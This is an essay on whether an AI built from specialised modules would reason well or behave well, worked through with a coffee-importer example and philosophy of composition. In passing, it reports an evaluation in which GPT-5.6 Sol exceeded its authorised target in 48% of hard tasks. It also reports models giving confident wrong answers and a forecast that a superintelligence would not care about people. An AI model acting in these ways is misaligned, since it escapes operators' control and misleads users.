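# Would a mind assembled from specialised AI modules be rational or good?

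## What is being asked, and when does a whole share the properties of its parts?

Much of artificial intelligence has consisted of narrow systems, each of which does one kind of task, such as recognising objects in photographs or forecasting a price. One way to build a general AI would be to connect many of them. Engineers would build or train each component, or module, for one kind of task and give it limited access to the other modules' information. Together, the modules would form an assembled system, which handles tasks that no module handles alone. Marvin Minsky described the human mind in roughly this way in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, and some AI safety researchers now discuss a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, on which artificial general intelligence (AGI) first appears as a network of narrower agents. Whether an assembled system would reason well and whether it would behave well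 are separate questions, and both are hard to discuss in the abstract.

Suppose a coffee importer builds a system from specialised AI modules. A vision system reads satellite images of farms and estimates each harvest in tonnes. A market predictor uses past prices and shipping records to forecast the price for each month. A planner searches for the cheapest purchasing schedule that keeps the warehouse stocked. A language model turns orders into letters to growers and the growers' replies into filled-in forms. A controller, a few thousand lines of ordinary code, determines when each module runs and passes one module's output to another. The importer's staff typed the goal (coffee in the warehouse at the lowest cost) into the planner's settings, and nothing else in the system represents it.

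The planner comes closest to reasoning, since it compares options. But it compares only the figures it receives, and it would use the same procedure to schedule deliveries of sand. No module contains a preference about how the growers fare.

### How engineers join modules

By 2026 engineers routinely joined components in at least four ways. The first is routing, in which one component sends each task to another. The coffee system's controller is a simple case. Commercial routers usually choose between whole language models. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) treats the router as a layer separate from the independently trained models it selects among. According to Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots assistants pick a model for each task and can use several on one job. Routing can also serve as a safeguard.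 Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes separate classifiers that check requests for possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply.

A language model can also join the modules itself by calling tools. It might pass a sum to a calculator or a chess position to a chess engine, then continue with the result. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) reports that current systems rarely call one model in isolation. The surrounding code fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, checks the output, and feeds the result of one prompt into the next. If the importer rebuilt the coffee system this way, the language model would replace the controller and request a price forecast whenever its output called for one.

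In a team of agents, each component is a model that can take a series of actions and respond to the results. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes such teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a lead agent assigns work to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel. The teammates have specialised roles, but each runs on a general language model.

Mixture-of-experts networks put the joining inside a single model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call this design the dominant choice for scaling up language models. A layer of such a network contains many small sub-networks, called experts. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a router scores all the experts, keeps the few with the highest scores and gives each a weight. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those few produce:

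y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and the weight gᵢ is zero for every expert the router doesn't select. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

The evidence is mixed on whether "experts" specialise by subject, as a biologist and a lawyer do. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tracked which experts the routers of three models chose for exam questions from 57 subjects, grouped into nine domains. The leading experts were mostly the same across domains, with an average overlap of about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts and found specialties much narrower than academic fields, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Two papers from November 2026 give more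 support to specialisation by subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that most experts centre on a few themes, with one expert for Java and Android and another for geography and weather. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that experts serve several domains but receive more traffic from some of them, by roughly 4 to 26 percentage points.

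These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues concluded that the shared group handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while peripheral experts hold domain-specific knowledge. But on any of these accounts, an expert is a poor example of a module, because developers train all the experts together as parts of one network, and each adds its output to a common stream that every later layer reads.

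Routers between separate models might look like better evidence that general ability comes from combining specialists. So far they are not. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, on 800 questions from eight categories of task. No router beat a rule that picks at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and some fell more than ten percentage points short. One reason is that the models hardly specialise. The researchers fitted the results of 26 models with a formula in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's general capability θ and the question's difficulty d:

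P(correct) = σ(θ − d)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding eight dimensions to the formula, so that models could differ in their particular strengths, reduced its prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24. The researchers tested single questions in English, and accept that developers may later turn to specialised models.

The strongest AI systems in late 2026 are general models rather than assemblies of narrow parts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model for computer use, software engineering, science and office work, and a model like that could probably do most of the importer's job alone. The coffee system therefore uses a modest language model, so that if the system turned out to reason about the coffee business, the reasoning could not have come ready-made from one module.

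### What "rational" and "good" can mean

People use "rational" in at least four senses. Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve one's goals, whatever they are. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. A machine's "belief" may be only an estimate that it stores and acts on.

The coffee system could have well-supported beliefs without making good purchases, or the reverse. Suppose the vision system detects frost damage in Brazil and the predictor correctly forecasts a price rise, but the controller delivers the forecast to the planner a day after the month's orders have gone out. The estimates fit the evidence, but the purchases are poor. Or suppose the predictor regularly exaggerates the risk of a shortage, while the planner's settings understate the cost of an empty warehouse. The two errors may cancel out, so that the importer buys about the right amount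 of coffee based on a belief that the evidence does not support.

Coherence is having beliefs and preferences that do not contradict one another. The vision system might report a small harvest while the predictor, which never receives the images, forecasts falling prices on the assumption of a large one. Each estimate may be the best that the module's own data allow, but they cannot both be right. Estimates can also agree and all be wrong, as would happen if the vision system mistook shade-grown coffee for forest and every other module used its figures.

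A system can also be reasonable, meaning that it changes its beliefs, and perhaps its goals, when given good arguments. A grower writes to point out that the harvest estimate includes trees that burned last year. The language model drafts a polite reply and files the letter, but the estimate stays the same because nothing in the system connects letters to harvest estimates. Such a system might make money for years even though no argument could change its estimates or its goal.

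"Good" also has two senses. Good behaviour means acting without seriously harming others, whatever the motive. Good values are goals that include concern for others. If the importer programmed the controller to reject every contract below a fair price, the system would treat growers decently even though none of its goals concerned them. If the staff instead added growers' incomes to the planner's goal, the system would have something closer to good values, but a run of bad forecasts could still lead it to promise purchases, cancel them and ruin the farms.

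Tests of AI systems mostly measure behaviour. OpenAI, for instance, measured how often its models went beyond the authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement in conduct, but it does not show what goals, if any, produced that conduct.

A system can also be rational in one of these senses without being good. A highly efficient coffee system pursuing its original goal might use the frost images to find growers in trouble and offer them less.

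### When a property passes from parts to whole

A whole does not always share the properties of its parts. If every module in the coffee system is excellent at its job, or cold and mechanical, it does not follow that the system is too. Logicians call this faulty inference the fallacy of composition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a team of excellent researchers that is still a poor team because its members cannot work together. The fallacy of division is the reverse mistake of assuming that the parts must share the properties of the whole. An excellent team may include someone essential who does administration and no research. According to *The Fallacy of Composition* (2015), writers often confuse the two fallacies, theorists have studied composition little, and textbooks illustrate it with trivial examples.

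Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound, however. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst proposed that a property passes from parts to whole only if it meets two conditions. It must be absolute, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard for its kind. "Big" fails this condition, because a big mouse is not a big animal. The property must also be structure-independent, meaning that it does not depend on how the parts are arranged. Peas in a tin are green in any order, but sentences make a novel only in some orders.

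Four properties show the possible combinations:

| | Arrangement makes no difference | Arrangement makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| **No standard of comparison** | made of metal: passes | round: does not pass |
| **A standard of comparison** | light: does not pass | good: does not pass |

If every part of the cabinet that houses the importer's computers is metal, the cabinet is metal, however the engineers bolt it together. But if every part is light, the cabinet may not be. Although rearranging the parts doesn't change their total weight, "light" means a few grams for a bracket and much more for a cabinet, so a thousand light brackets can make a heavy cabinet.

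The standard for "round" is the same for a whole as for its parts, but whether the whole is round depends on how the parts are arranged. Ten round coins in a row make a line. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give the example of four triangles, which make a larger triangle in one arrangement and a rectangle in another. "Good" doesn't necessarily carry over from parts to whole either, because both the standard and the arrangement matter. A football team of world-class players is judged by a different standard from its players, and it won't meet that standard unless they play well together.

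The scheme extends easily to rationality, which their paper does not discuss. Whether a system buys well can depend on how its modules are arranged. If the importer's engineers change one connection so that the frost forecast reaches the planner before the orders go out, a system that bought badly now buys well with the same modules. Reasonableness also depends on arrangement, because it depends on whether any path leads from a grower's letter to a harvest estimate. So does coherence, since two internally consistent modules can contradict each other, and the connections between them determine whether anything removes the contradiction.

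The standards of rationality mostly change between module and system too. The market predictor has done its job if its forecast fits the price data, its only evidence. A forecast on which the whole system acts ought to fit the satellite images and the growers' letters as well, so the same forecast can be a rational belief for the module and a careless one for the system. The standard for instrumental rationality also changes, from achieving a low forecasting error to getting coffee into the warehouse. Coherence is arguably an exception. Its standard, like that for "round", stays the same because two beliefs either contradict each other or do not, but coherent parts still do not guarantee a coherent whole.

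The test proves less than its table might suggest. Nobody can tell from the word "rational" alone that the property depends on how the parts are arranged, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst say this has to be settled case by case. In the example, changing a connection showed the dependence. The test only establishes what follows from it, which is that good modules do not guarantee a good system. Good modules may still be evidence of one. A team of excellent researchers is more likely to do well than a team of poor ones, and a coffee system whose predictor does no better than chance will probably not time its purchases well under any arrangement.

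### The opposite mistake

The same error has a negative form, which is to infer that a whole lacks a property because its parts lack it. An example is the argument that the assembled system cannot reason about the coffee business because no module does. Chemistry provides a counterexample to this kind of inference, which van Eemeren and Grootendorst also use. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they make table salt, which is safe to eat.

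A property can pass from parts to whole even if its absence does not. Fallacy Files, a website on logical fallacies, borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "expansive" for properties that a whole has whenever all its parts have them. Visibility is expansive but invisibility is not, since invisible cells make up a visible body. The inferences "every part has it, so the whole has it" and "no part has it, so the whole lacks it" therefore need separate defences.

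Aristotle discusses the version about goodness in the *Rhetoric*. In a passage that ICAR's *Composition and Division* quotes, he considers the argument that "one good thing cannot be made up of two bad things" and calls the whole line of argument fallacious. A critic relies on a similar argument when claiming that modules without values could never add up to a system that treats growers decently.

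Optimists gain only a little from this, because refuting a bad argument against rational assembled systems does not supply a good argument for them. A system of unreasoning parts can reason only if the parts are arranged in the right way, so anyone who predicts that it will reason should be able to describe that arrangement, or at least a process that would find it. Pessimists can argue better from the structure than from the parts. In this particular system, the growers' letters are not connected to the harvest estimates, so pessimists can soundly conclude that it will not respond to a grower's argument.

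### Inferences to keep apart

The claim that a mind assembled from AI modules would be rational and good, like the claim that it would be neither, can rest on any of several inferences. In terms of the coffee system they are these:

- The processors carry out logical operations, so the system's conclusions will be logical.
- No module reasons about the coffee business, so the system does not.
- Every module does its own job well, so the system serves the importer's goal well.
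- The system serves the importer's goal well, so its beliefs fit the evidence and it would listen to a good argument.
- The system reasons well, so it will treat the growers well.
- No module can harm a grower by itself, so the system cannot.
- No module has any concern for growers, so the system will harm them.
- The system treats growers well, so their welfare is among its goals.

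## Does running on logical hardware make a mind logical?

The expectation that computers will think logically is older than computers. Some people who hold it also expect a thinking computer to be good. Written out in full, their argument runs like this:

1. A computer's circuits follow the rules of logic.
2. A thing's conduct expresses what it is made of.
3. So a mind that runs on a computer will think logically.
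4. A mind that thinks logically will be reasonable, and will change its beliefs when it meets a good argument.
5. A reasonable mind will be good.

Whether reasonable minds are good is a question about values, and it would arise for a mind made of anything. The earlier steps of the argument are about hardware. The circuits do follow the rules of logic, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a mind running on them is logical.

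A processor consists largely of logic gates, tiny circuits whose output depends only on their inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. When both gates receive the same two inputs, their outputs give the sum. If both inputs are 1, the AND gate outputs 1 and the XOR gate outputs 0, which together form "10", or two in binary. Engineers call the gates logical because 1 can stand for "true" and 0 for "false", so an AND gate computes whether "A and B" is true.

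But a logic gate only produces the output that a small table lists for its inputs, without inferring anything. Engineers can combine gates to match any larger table. Suppose the coffee system decides whether to buy based on three yes-or-no facts: whether there is frost, whether the price is rising and whether the warehouse is full. The three facts have eight possible combinations, and a buying policy gives a yes or a no for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. One policy is to buy when there is frost and the warehouse has room. Another is to buy only when the warehouse is full. Gates can carry out either policy flawlessly. With 20 facts, the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits, and there is a possible circuit for every policy. Knowing that a system runs on logic gates therefore gives no information about which policy it follows.

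### Which step is essentialist?

Logical circuits do little to determine whether a mind running on them is logical, so the argument depends on the essentialist claim that a thing's conduct expresses what it is made of.

In philosophy, essentialism is the view that things of a certain kind share an inner nature that makes them what they are. Psychologists study the human tendency to think this way, whether or not such natures exist. Gelman, in *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004), distinguishes the two and thinks that essentialism describes the world poorly. For instance, biological species evolve and vary, and castes have no underlying essence. The evidence that people think in essentialist terms is much stronger.

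Medin and Ortony (1989), in *Psychological essentialism*, gave the psychological thesis its standard form. As Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001) summarise it, people act as if a concept had essential properties, which determine what falls under it and produce the features anyone can see. People don't have to know what the essence is; a child can be certain that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger without knowing what it is. Medin and Ortony called this kind of belief a placeholder.

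In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman (2025) describes several ways to detect essentialist beliefs. In one task, the experimenter describes a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit, then asks whether it will prefer carrots or a banana. In another, the experimenter asks whether a dog could still bark if someone took out everything inside it. By age four or five, children tend to say that the rabbit will prefer carrots and that the dog could not bark. By seven or eight, they also judge that a heart transplant from a mean person would make the recipient somewhat meaner.

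A language model runs on chips that perform logical operations, but that is not a good reason to expect the model itself to be logical. It learns from the writing of millions of people, who contradict themselves, exaggerate and guess.

This is only an analogy, though. The experiments Gelman describes are about animals, natural substances and groups of people, and Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017) say that essentialism applies most obviously to natural kinds, especially biological ones. Turing, Minsky, and Yudkowsky and Soares, whose replies to the argument follow, do not call it essentialist. The word "essentialist" describes the form of the inference but does not establish why any particular person accepts it.

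An inference can be essentialist and still be correct. Essentialist thinking leads people to look past appearances for hidden structure, which Gelman counts as part of the scientific impulse. Someone who learns that a clear liquid is H₂O can predict its boiling point quite well. Learning that a mind runs on logic gates might in principle be just as informative.

Logic gates are not the essence of a mind that runs on them, and Gelman's notion of a causal essence helps to explain why. A causal essence is whatever produces and sustains a thing's other typical properties, as Gelman suggests DNA might do for tigers. DNA is a plausible candidate because a tiger's DNA differs from a rabbit's. But a careful program and a reckless one can run on the same processor, so its gates cannot explain the difference between them, even though they help to cause everything that either program does. An essentialist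 who chose the program instead of the processor would have a much better argument, but it would no longer be an argument from logical hardware.

### Mistakes that a faultless machine can make

The mathematician Alan Turing addressed a simple form of this expectation, the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, in his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing (1950) replied that the claim confuses "errors of functioning" with "errors of conclusion". A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to do something its designers did not intend. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition cannot make errors of this kind. A machine makes an error of conclusion when it outputs a statement that is false. A machine in perfect working order could do this by repeatedly printing "0 = 1". It could also do so while drawing general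 conclusions from its observations, because any method for doing that will sometimes be wrong.

Turing's point about meaning shows why better hardware could not solve the problem. The circuits determine which signals come out, but not what the signals mean. Suppose that in the coffee system a 1 means "no frost" in the vision system's output but "frost" in the planner's input. Every frost report the planner uses is then false, even though every gate works. The engineer's mistake is in the convention for what 1 stands for, so nobody could find it by testing the processor.

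Exact hardware can also be programmed to give inexact answers. Turing imagined a digital computer imitating a differential analyser, an older machine that calculated with continuous quantities and was never quite accurate. To reproduce the analyser's errors when asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

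Turing also offered an explanation for beliefs of this kind, which competes with the essentialist one. A person sees thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and generalises from this poor sample to all machines. Someone who has only used pocket calculators might expect correct answers from computers in the same way, without any theory about inner natures.

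The two explanations predict different reactions to a chatbot that invents a legal case. Someone who was generalising from calculators should drop the expectation, or at least limit it to calculators. Someone with an essentialist belief is more likely to explain the invention away, perhaps as a glitch, or as a human failing that the machine picked up and a true machine intelligence would lack. Both sorts of people probably exist, but the charge of essentialism fits only those who explain the invention away.

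### Poe, Kasparov and the chess machine

In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe watched a demonstration of the Turk, a chess-playing automaton touring the United States. Most people already thought a human was controlling it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path to Mystery Writing*, and Poe set out to prove it in an essay, "Maelzel's Chess-Player". One of his arguments was that a "pure machine" would always win, whereas the Turk sometimes lost. He reasoned that once somebody had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it would let the machine win a game, and extending it further would let it win every game. The Turk was a hoax, but Library of America (2018) finds in this argument an overconfidence in "the invincibility of logic-based technologies".

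The argument that logical hardware makes a mind logical fails. Such hardware can't guarantee that a machine wins a game, because two machines running on it could not both win against each other. A machine that always made the first legal move in alphabetical order would follow its rule perfectly and still lose to almost anyone.

Marvin Minsky used Poe's argument as his example in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a short chapter of *The Society of Mind*. He argued that people confuse an agent, a part simple enough to understand, with an agency, a group of parts considered by what they accomplish together. Designers who build a machine on neat logical principles know how it works inside, and they mistakenly expect its outward behaviour to be equally neat. But logical language can also describe illogical reasoning. For example, any processor can follow the clear rule "If the warehouse is full, buy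 more coffee", even though the rule makes little sense.

Minsky also doubted that even good thinking relies much on logic. Many problem-solvers generate possible solutions and then test them. Logic can help with the testing, but it cannot determine which ideas to generate, just as grammar can help identify a badly formed sentence but cannot supply anything to say. A logical system with no goal would keep producing truths such as "If 4 is 5, then pigs can fly." Minsky presented the claim that people seldom reason by logic as a suspicion, and offered no experiments to support it. His reply to Poe does not depend on that claim, only on the difference between how a part works and how the whole behaves.

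Douglas Hofstadter argued in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the rational and the irrational can coexist on different levels of one system. A confused person's neurons still obey the laws of physics, and Hofstadter saw no reason why faultless computer hardware could not support confusion or forgetfulness in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that artificial superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, call the broader habit "mechanomorphism", meaning thinking about an AI as if it were a "mere machine". They use the term in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their main example is also about chess. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, said that no machine would ever beat him and that programs would lack intuition and imagination. In the first game of his 1996 match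 against IBM's computer Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate return, which Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match and lost the next one, in 1997.

Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of continuations and judged the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. When the search went deep enough, the long-term effects of a weak pawn structure showed up as better or worse positions, so the computer chose its moves accordingly without having acquired a feeling for pawn structure. Kasparov seems to have expected a machine to find only moves that feel logical to a human player, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are partly guessing at his reasons.

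Poe and Kasparov both assumed that a machine will play chess like a machine, but Poe concluded that it would always win and Kasparov that it would never beat him. Deep Blue proved both wrong by losing three games to Kasparov in 1996 and winning their rematch in 1997. If an idea about a thing's nature can support opposite predictions, it probably isn't what produces them. Each man also relied on his own picture of what machines are like.

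### A contradiction on a perfect adder

A small program can do exact arithmetic and still have incoherent beliefs. Suppose the importer's programmer gives the controller a list of statements and a few rules for trading on them. Each statement is a string of four bits. Changing the first bit from 0 to 1 negates the statement, so 0101 might mean "Brazil's harvest will be short" and 1101 "Brazil's harvest will not be short". The vision system detects frost and adds 0101 to the list, and the market predictor adds 1101. One rule buys 100 tonnes of coffee whenever 0101 is on the list, and another sells 100 tonnes whenever 1101 is.

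On Monday the warehouse holds 500 tonnes of coffee. The program finds 0101, and the adder computes 500 + 100 = 600. The program then finds 1101, and the adder computes 600 − 100 = 500. Each trade costs $2,000 in fees, and the adder correctly puts the day's fees at $4,000. If the program runs once a week, the importer pays $208,000 in fees over the year and ends it with the same amount of coffee.

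The adder got every sum right, and an engineer who inspected it would find nothing to repair. In Turing's terms, there was no error of functioning. But one of the two statements must be false, so there was an error of conclusion.

The programmer could easily fix this case by having the program flip the first bit of each new statement and look for a match in the list before adding the statement. The same processor would run the check, so whether the system contradicts itself here depends on a few lines of code.

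Other contradictions are harder to find. "The harvest will be short", "If the harvest is short, the price will rise" and "The price will not rise" cannot all be true, yet any two of them can be. To prove that a list of statements is consistent, a program has to show that some combination of facts would make them all true. With 300 separate yes-or-no facts there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good algorithms usually avoid checking most of them, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. So even a programmer trying to build a coherent system would have to settle for checks that miss some contradictions.

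More logic might even make the program worse. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The program's list contains both "The harvest will be short" and "The harvest will not be short". From the first, the program may infer "The harvest will be short or the warehouse is on fire". The second rules out a short harvest, so the warehouse must be on fire. Both steps are valid, so a program that applied such rules without restraint and acted on its conclusions would respond to a fire it had no evidence for.

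### How often a current model guesses

Language models make errors of conclusion on working hardware all the time, and one firm measures a common variety. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, asks them factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

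The rate measures how often, on questions it did not get right, the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates on the benchmark, about 4%. Both companies' models run on chips built from logic gates, so logical hardware cannot explain the difference.

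Models have become more accurate since Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were then more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly on a revised version that left out questions that had become too easy.

It would be a mistake to treat the 59% as a direct measure of irrationality, though. The benchmark's main score rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and ignores refusals, with zero meaning as many right as wrong. Suppose each correct answer earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. A guess with probability p of being right then changes the score on average by

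p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Guessing raises the expected score whenever p, the chance of being right, is above one half. Imagine a model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a 60% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to guess, it scores 60 and has a hallucination rate of 0%. If it guesses every time, it gets about 24 more right and 16 wrong, for a score of 68 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

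Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest main score (67), may be a real case. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. A high rate can therefore come from a model that guesses sensibly or from one that cannot tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. In either case, a reader who takes a wrong guess for fact ends up with a false belief, even though no circuit has failed.

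### What the hardware does guarantee

The whole computer does share some properties of its circuits, such as determinism. A machine is deterministic if its present state and inputs fix its next state. If every gate is deterministic, and so is the timing of the signals between gates, then the whole computer is deterministic, because its state is just the states of all its parts taken together. Determinism also meets one of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's conditions for inferring that a whole has a property its parts have, since the standard for determinism is the same for large things as for small ones.

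How the parts are arranged can affect even simple arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the most common format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. When several processors add up a long list, the total can vary between runs if their partial sums arrive in a different order, even though every processor is deterministic. A deterministic system can also be illogical, as was the program that bought and sold the same 100 tonnes every week.

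A mind that runs on a computer can also be copied exactly, because a computer can copy a file of any length without an error. The importer could install an identical coffee system at a second warehouse, with everything the first one had learned. The copy would have the same mistakes, so agreement between the two systems would be little evidence that either was right.

Proof checking is the case that best fits the original argument. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every line is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a valid rule. Valid rules preserve truth, so if the premises are true, the conclusion is true, however long the proof. Exact hardware helps a great deal here. A reasoner that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A checker with correct code on a working processor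 can complete millions of steps without one.

So an optimist can reasonably say that digital hardware makes it easier to build a system that reasons validly. But somebody has to write the checker and ensure that the rest of the system follows its results. The checker also can't guarantee that the premises are true. In the coffee system, it could certify that a purchasing schedule is the cheapest for a given price forecast, but the forecast could still be wrong. Most of what the importer needs to know about frost, prices and growers can't be deduced from axioms that the staff could safely write down.

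The charge of essentialism also doesn't apply to many arguments for rational machines. Someone might expect an AI to reason well because its developers are trying to build one that does, because its training rewarded correct answers, or because customers abandon systems that lose them money. These arguments may be wrong, but they are about how people make and choose AI systems, so the fact that logic gates can run a foolish program doesn't refute them.

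The charge does apply to some pessimists. Like the optimist, they infer conduct from material when they take the familiar view that an AI must be cold, calculating and indifferent to people because it is only a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this view in another supplement, *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*. They argue that running on a computer doesn't give a mind the qualities people associate with computers, any more than running on neurotransmitters gives human thought the qualities of chemistry. They compare the belief that machines must lack some crucial spark to the belief, held before people understood biochemistry, that living things contain a "vital essence".

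Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the rule to arguments on their own side. They reject the scenario in which an AI blindly carries out its task until it destroys humanity as a side effect, never realising that people wanted something else. The scenario treats an AI like a runaway lawnmower, but a system that was good at predicting the world would know what its operators had meant. They also criticise *The Matrix* for assuming that machines are unfeeling because they are machines, while also giving them a feeling, disgust at human emotion.

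They themselves forecast that a superintelligent AI would understand what people want but not care, because of how developers train it. That may be right or wrong, but the argument for it has to rest on the training. Similarly, a grower who distrusts the coffee system has reason to expect it to be ruthless because the staff gave the planner the goal of buying coffee at the lowest cost, not because of the processors it runs on.

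## Can parts that do not reason make a whole that does?

If the brain does a person's thinking, then parts that do not reason can make a whole that does, since a single neuron presumably does not weigh evidence. It is harder to say which arrangements of such parts reason well, and what reasoning well means. Mathematicians, economists and engineers have found several arrangements that make a whole more accurate or more effective than its parts, but each works only under conditions that a set of specialised modules may not meet.

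### Mindless agents and stupid clerks

In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky proposed that a mind can consist of many small parts, "each mindless by itself". His running example is Builder, an agency that builds towers from toy blocks. Builder relies on an agent that adds a block, which relies on others that find a block, get it and put it in place. These rely on still simpler agents that see, grasp, move and let go. The grasping agent closes a hand and has no information about towers.

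Minsky compared the question of how unreasoning parts can make a reasoning mind to the question of how boards can make a box that holds a mouse. No single board can hold a mouse, but each board blocks the mouse's escape in one direction, and six boards in the right positions block every direction. The arrangement of the boards fully explains how the box holds the mouse.

Minsky could not explain minds as completely as that. He wrote that mindless agents produce intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways", and the book sketches many such ways without combining them into a working mind. His best evidence came from a real block-building robot. *Examining the Society of Mind* recounts that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students spent several years writing the hundreds of small programs it needed. They found that no single method worked well alone. For example,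 the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision unless it also had information about which objects were likely to be there. Minsky concluded that only a society of different processes could be enough, but the experience supports a weaker conclusion, that none of the methods then available was enough by itself. Engineers now train single networks to recognise objects. Such a network may contain many different processes, but nobody had to write them one by one.

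The philosopher Daniel Dennett was worried about a regress. If a theory explains how a person understands English by describing an inner part that understands English, it has explained nothing, because the same question arises about the part. In a passage from his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, which he quoted in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Dennett described how AI programmers escape. They divide the whole task among subsystems such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers, and describe each as if it were a little person, or homunculus. Then they divide each of these into homunculi that are smaller and, more importantly, less clever. Eventually the homunculi only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, and a machine can replace them. (Dennett later came to think of the brain's parts as competitors more than as clerks in an orderly office, but he still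 thought they were much simpler than the mind they make up.)

The coffee importer's staff could use this method to work out whether the warehouse will run out before the next ship arrives. Suppose the warehouse holds 500 tonnes, customers take 60 tonnes a week, and the ship is nine weeks away. One component multiplies 60 by 9 and gets 540. Another subtracts 540 from 500 and gets −40. A third checks whether the result is below 0 and, since it is, triggers an order. No component has any information about coffee, but together they correctly answer a question about it, and the answer changes when the stock, the demand or the arrival date changes.

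A sceptic may say that this is arithmetic and not reasoning. Dennett would reply that larger feats of reasoning also break down into steps like these, so the sceptic must either name the level at which reasoning disappears or accept that it does not require parts that reason. That is a good reply to the argument that a system cannot reason because no module does. But somebody still has to know how to divide the task, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that this was possible for thinking that may draw on anything a person believes. The decomposition also does not show that the whole will reason well, because adders and comparators, like logic gates, can carry out a foolish policy as easily as a sensible one.

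### Three unreliable machines and a vote

The clearest results about combining parts well concern accuracy on a single question. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his methods was to give the same data to three identical machines and take the majority answer.

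Suppose each machine gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three machines each err independently with probability p = 0.1, their majority vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³ = 0.028, or about one time in 36. If three such trios then vote in the same way, the error falls to about 0.0023, even though each machine still errs one time in ten.

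Something has to count the votes, though, and it may fail too. If the vote counter reverses the result with probability ε, the system is wrong when the majority is wrong and the counter works, or when the majority is right and the counter fails. The total is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

If three machines are each wrong 10% of the time, and the counter that takes their majority vote fails 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 3.7% of the time. However good the machines are, the error rate can't fall below the counter's failure rate, ε. Von Neumann also found that if ε is one sixth or more and the inputs are better than chance, the output is always less reliable than they are, and after many rounds of voting it is no better than a coin toss.

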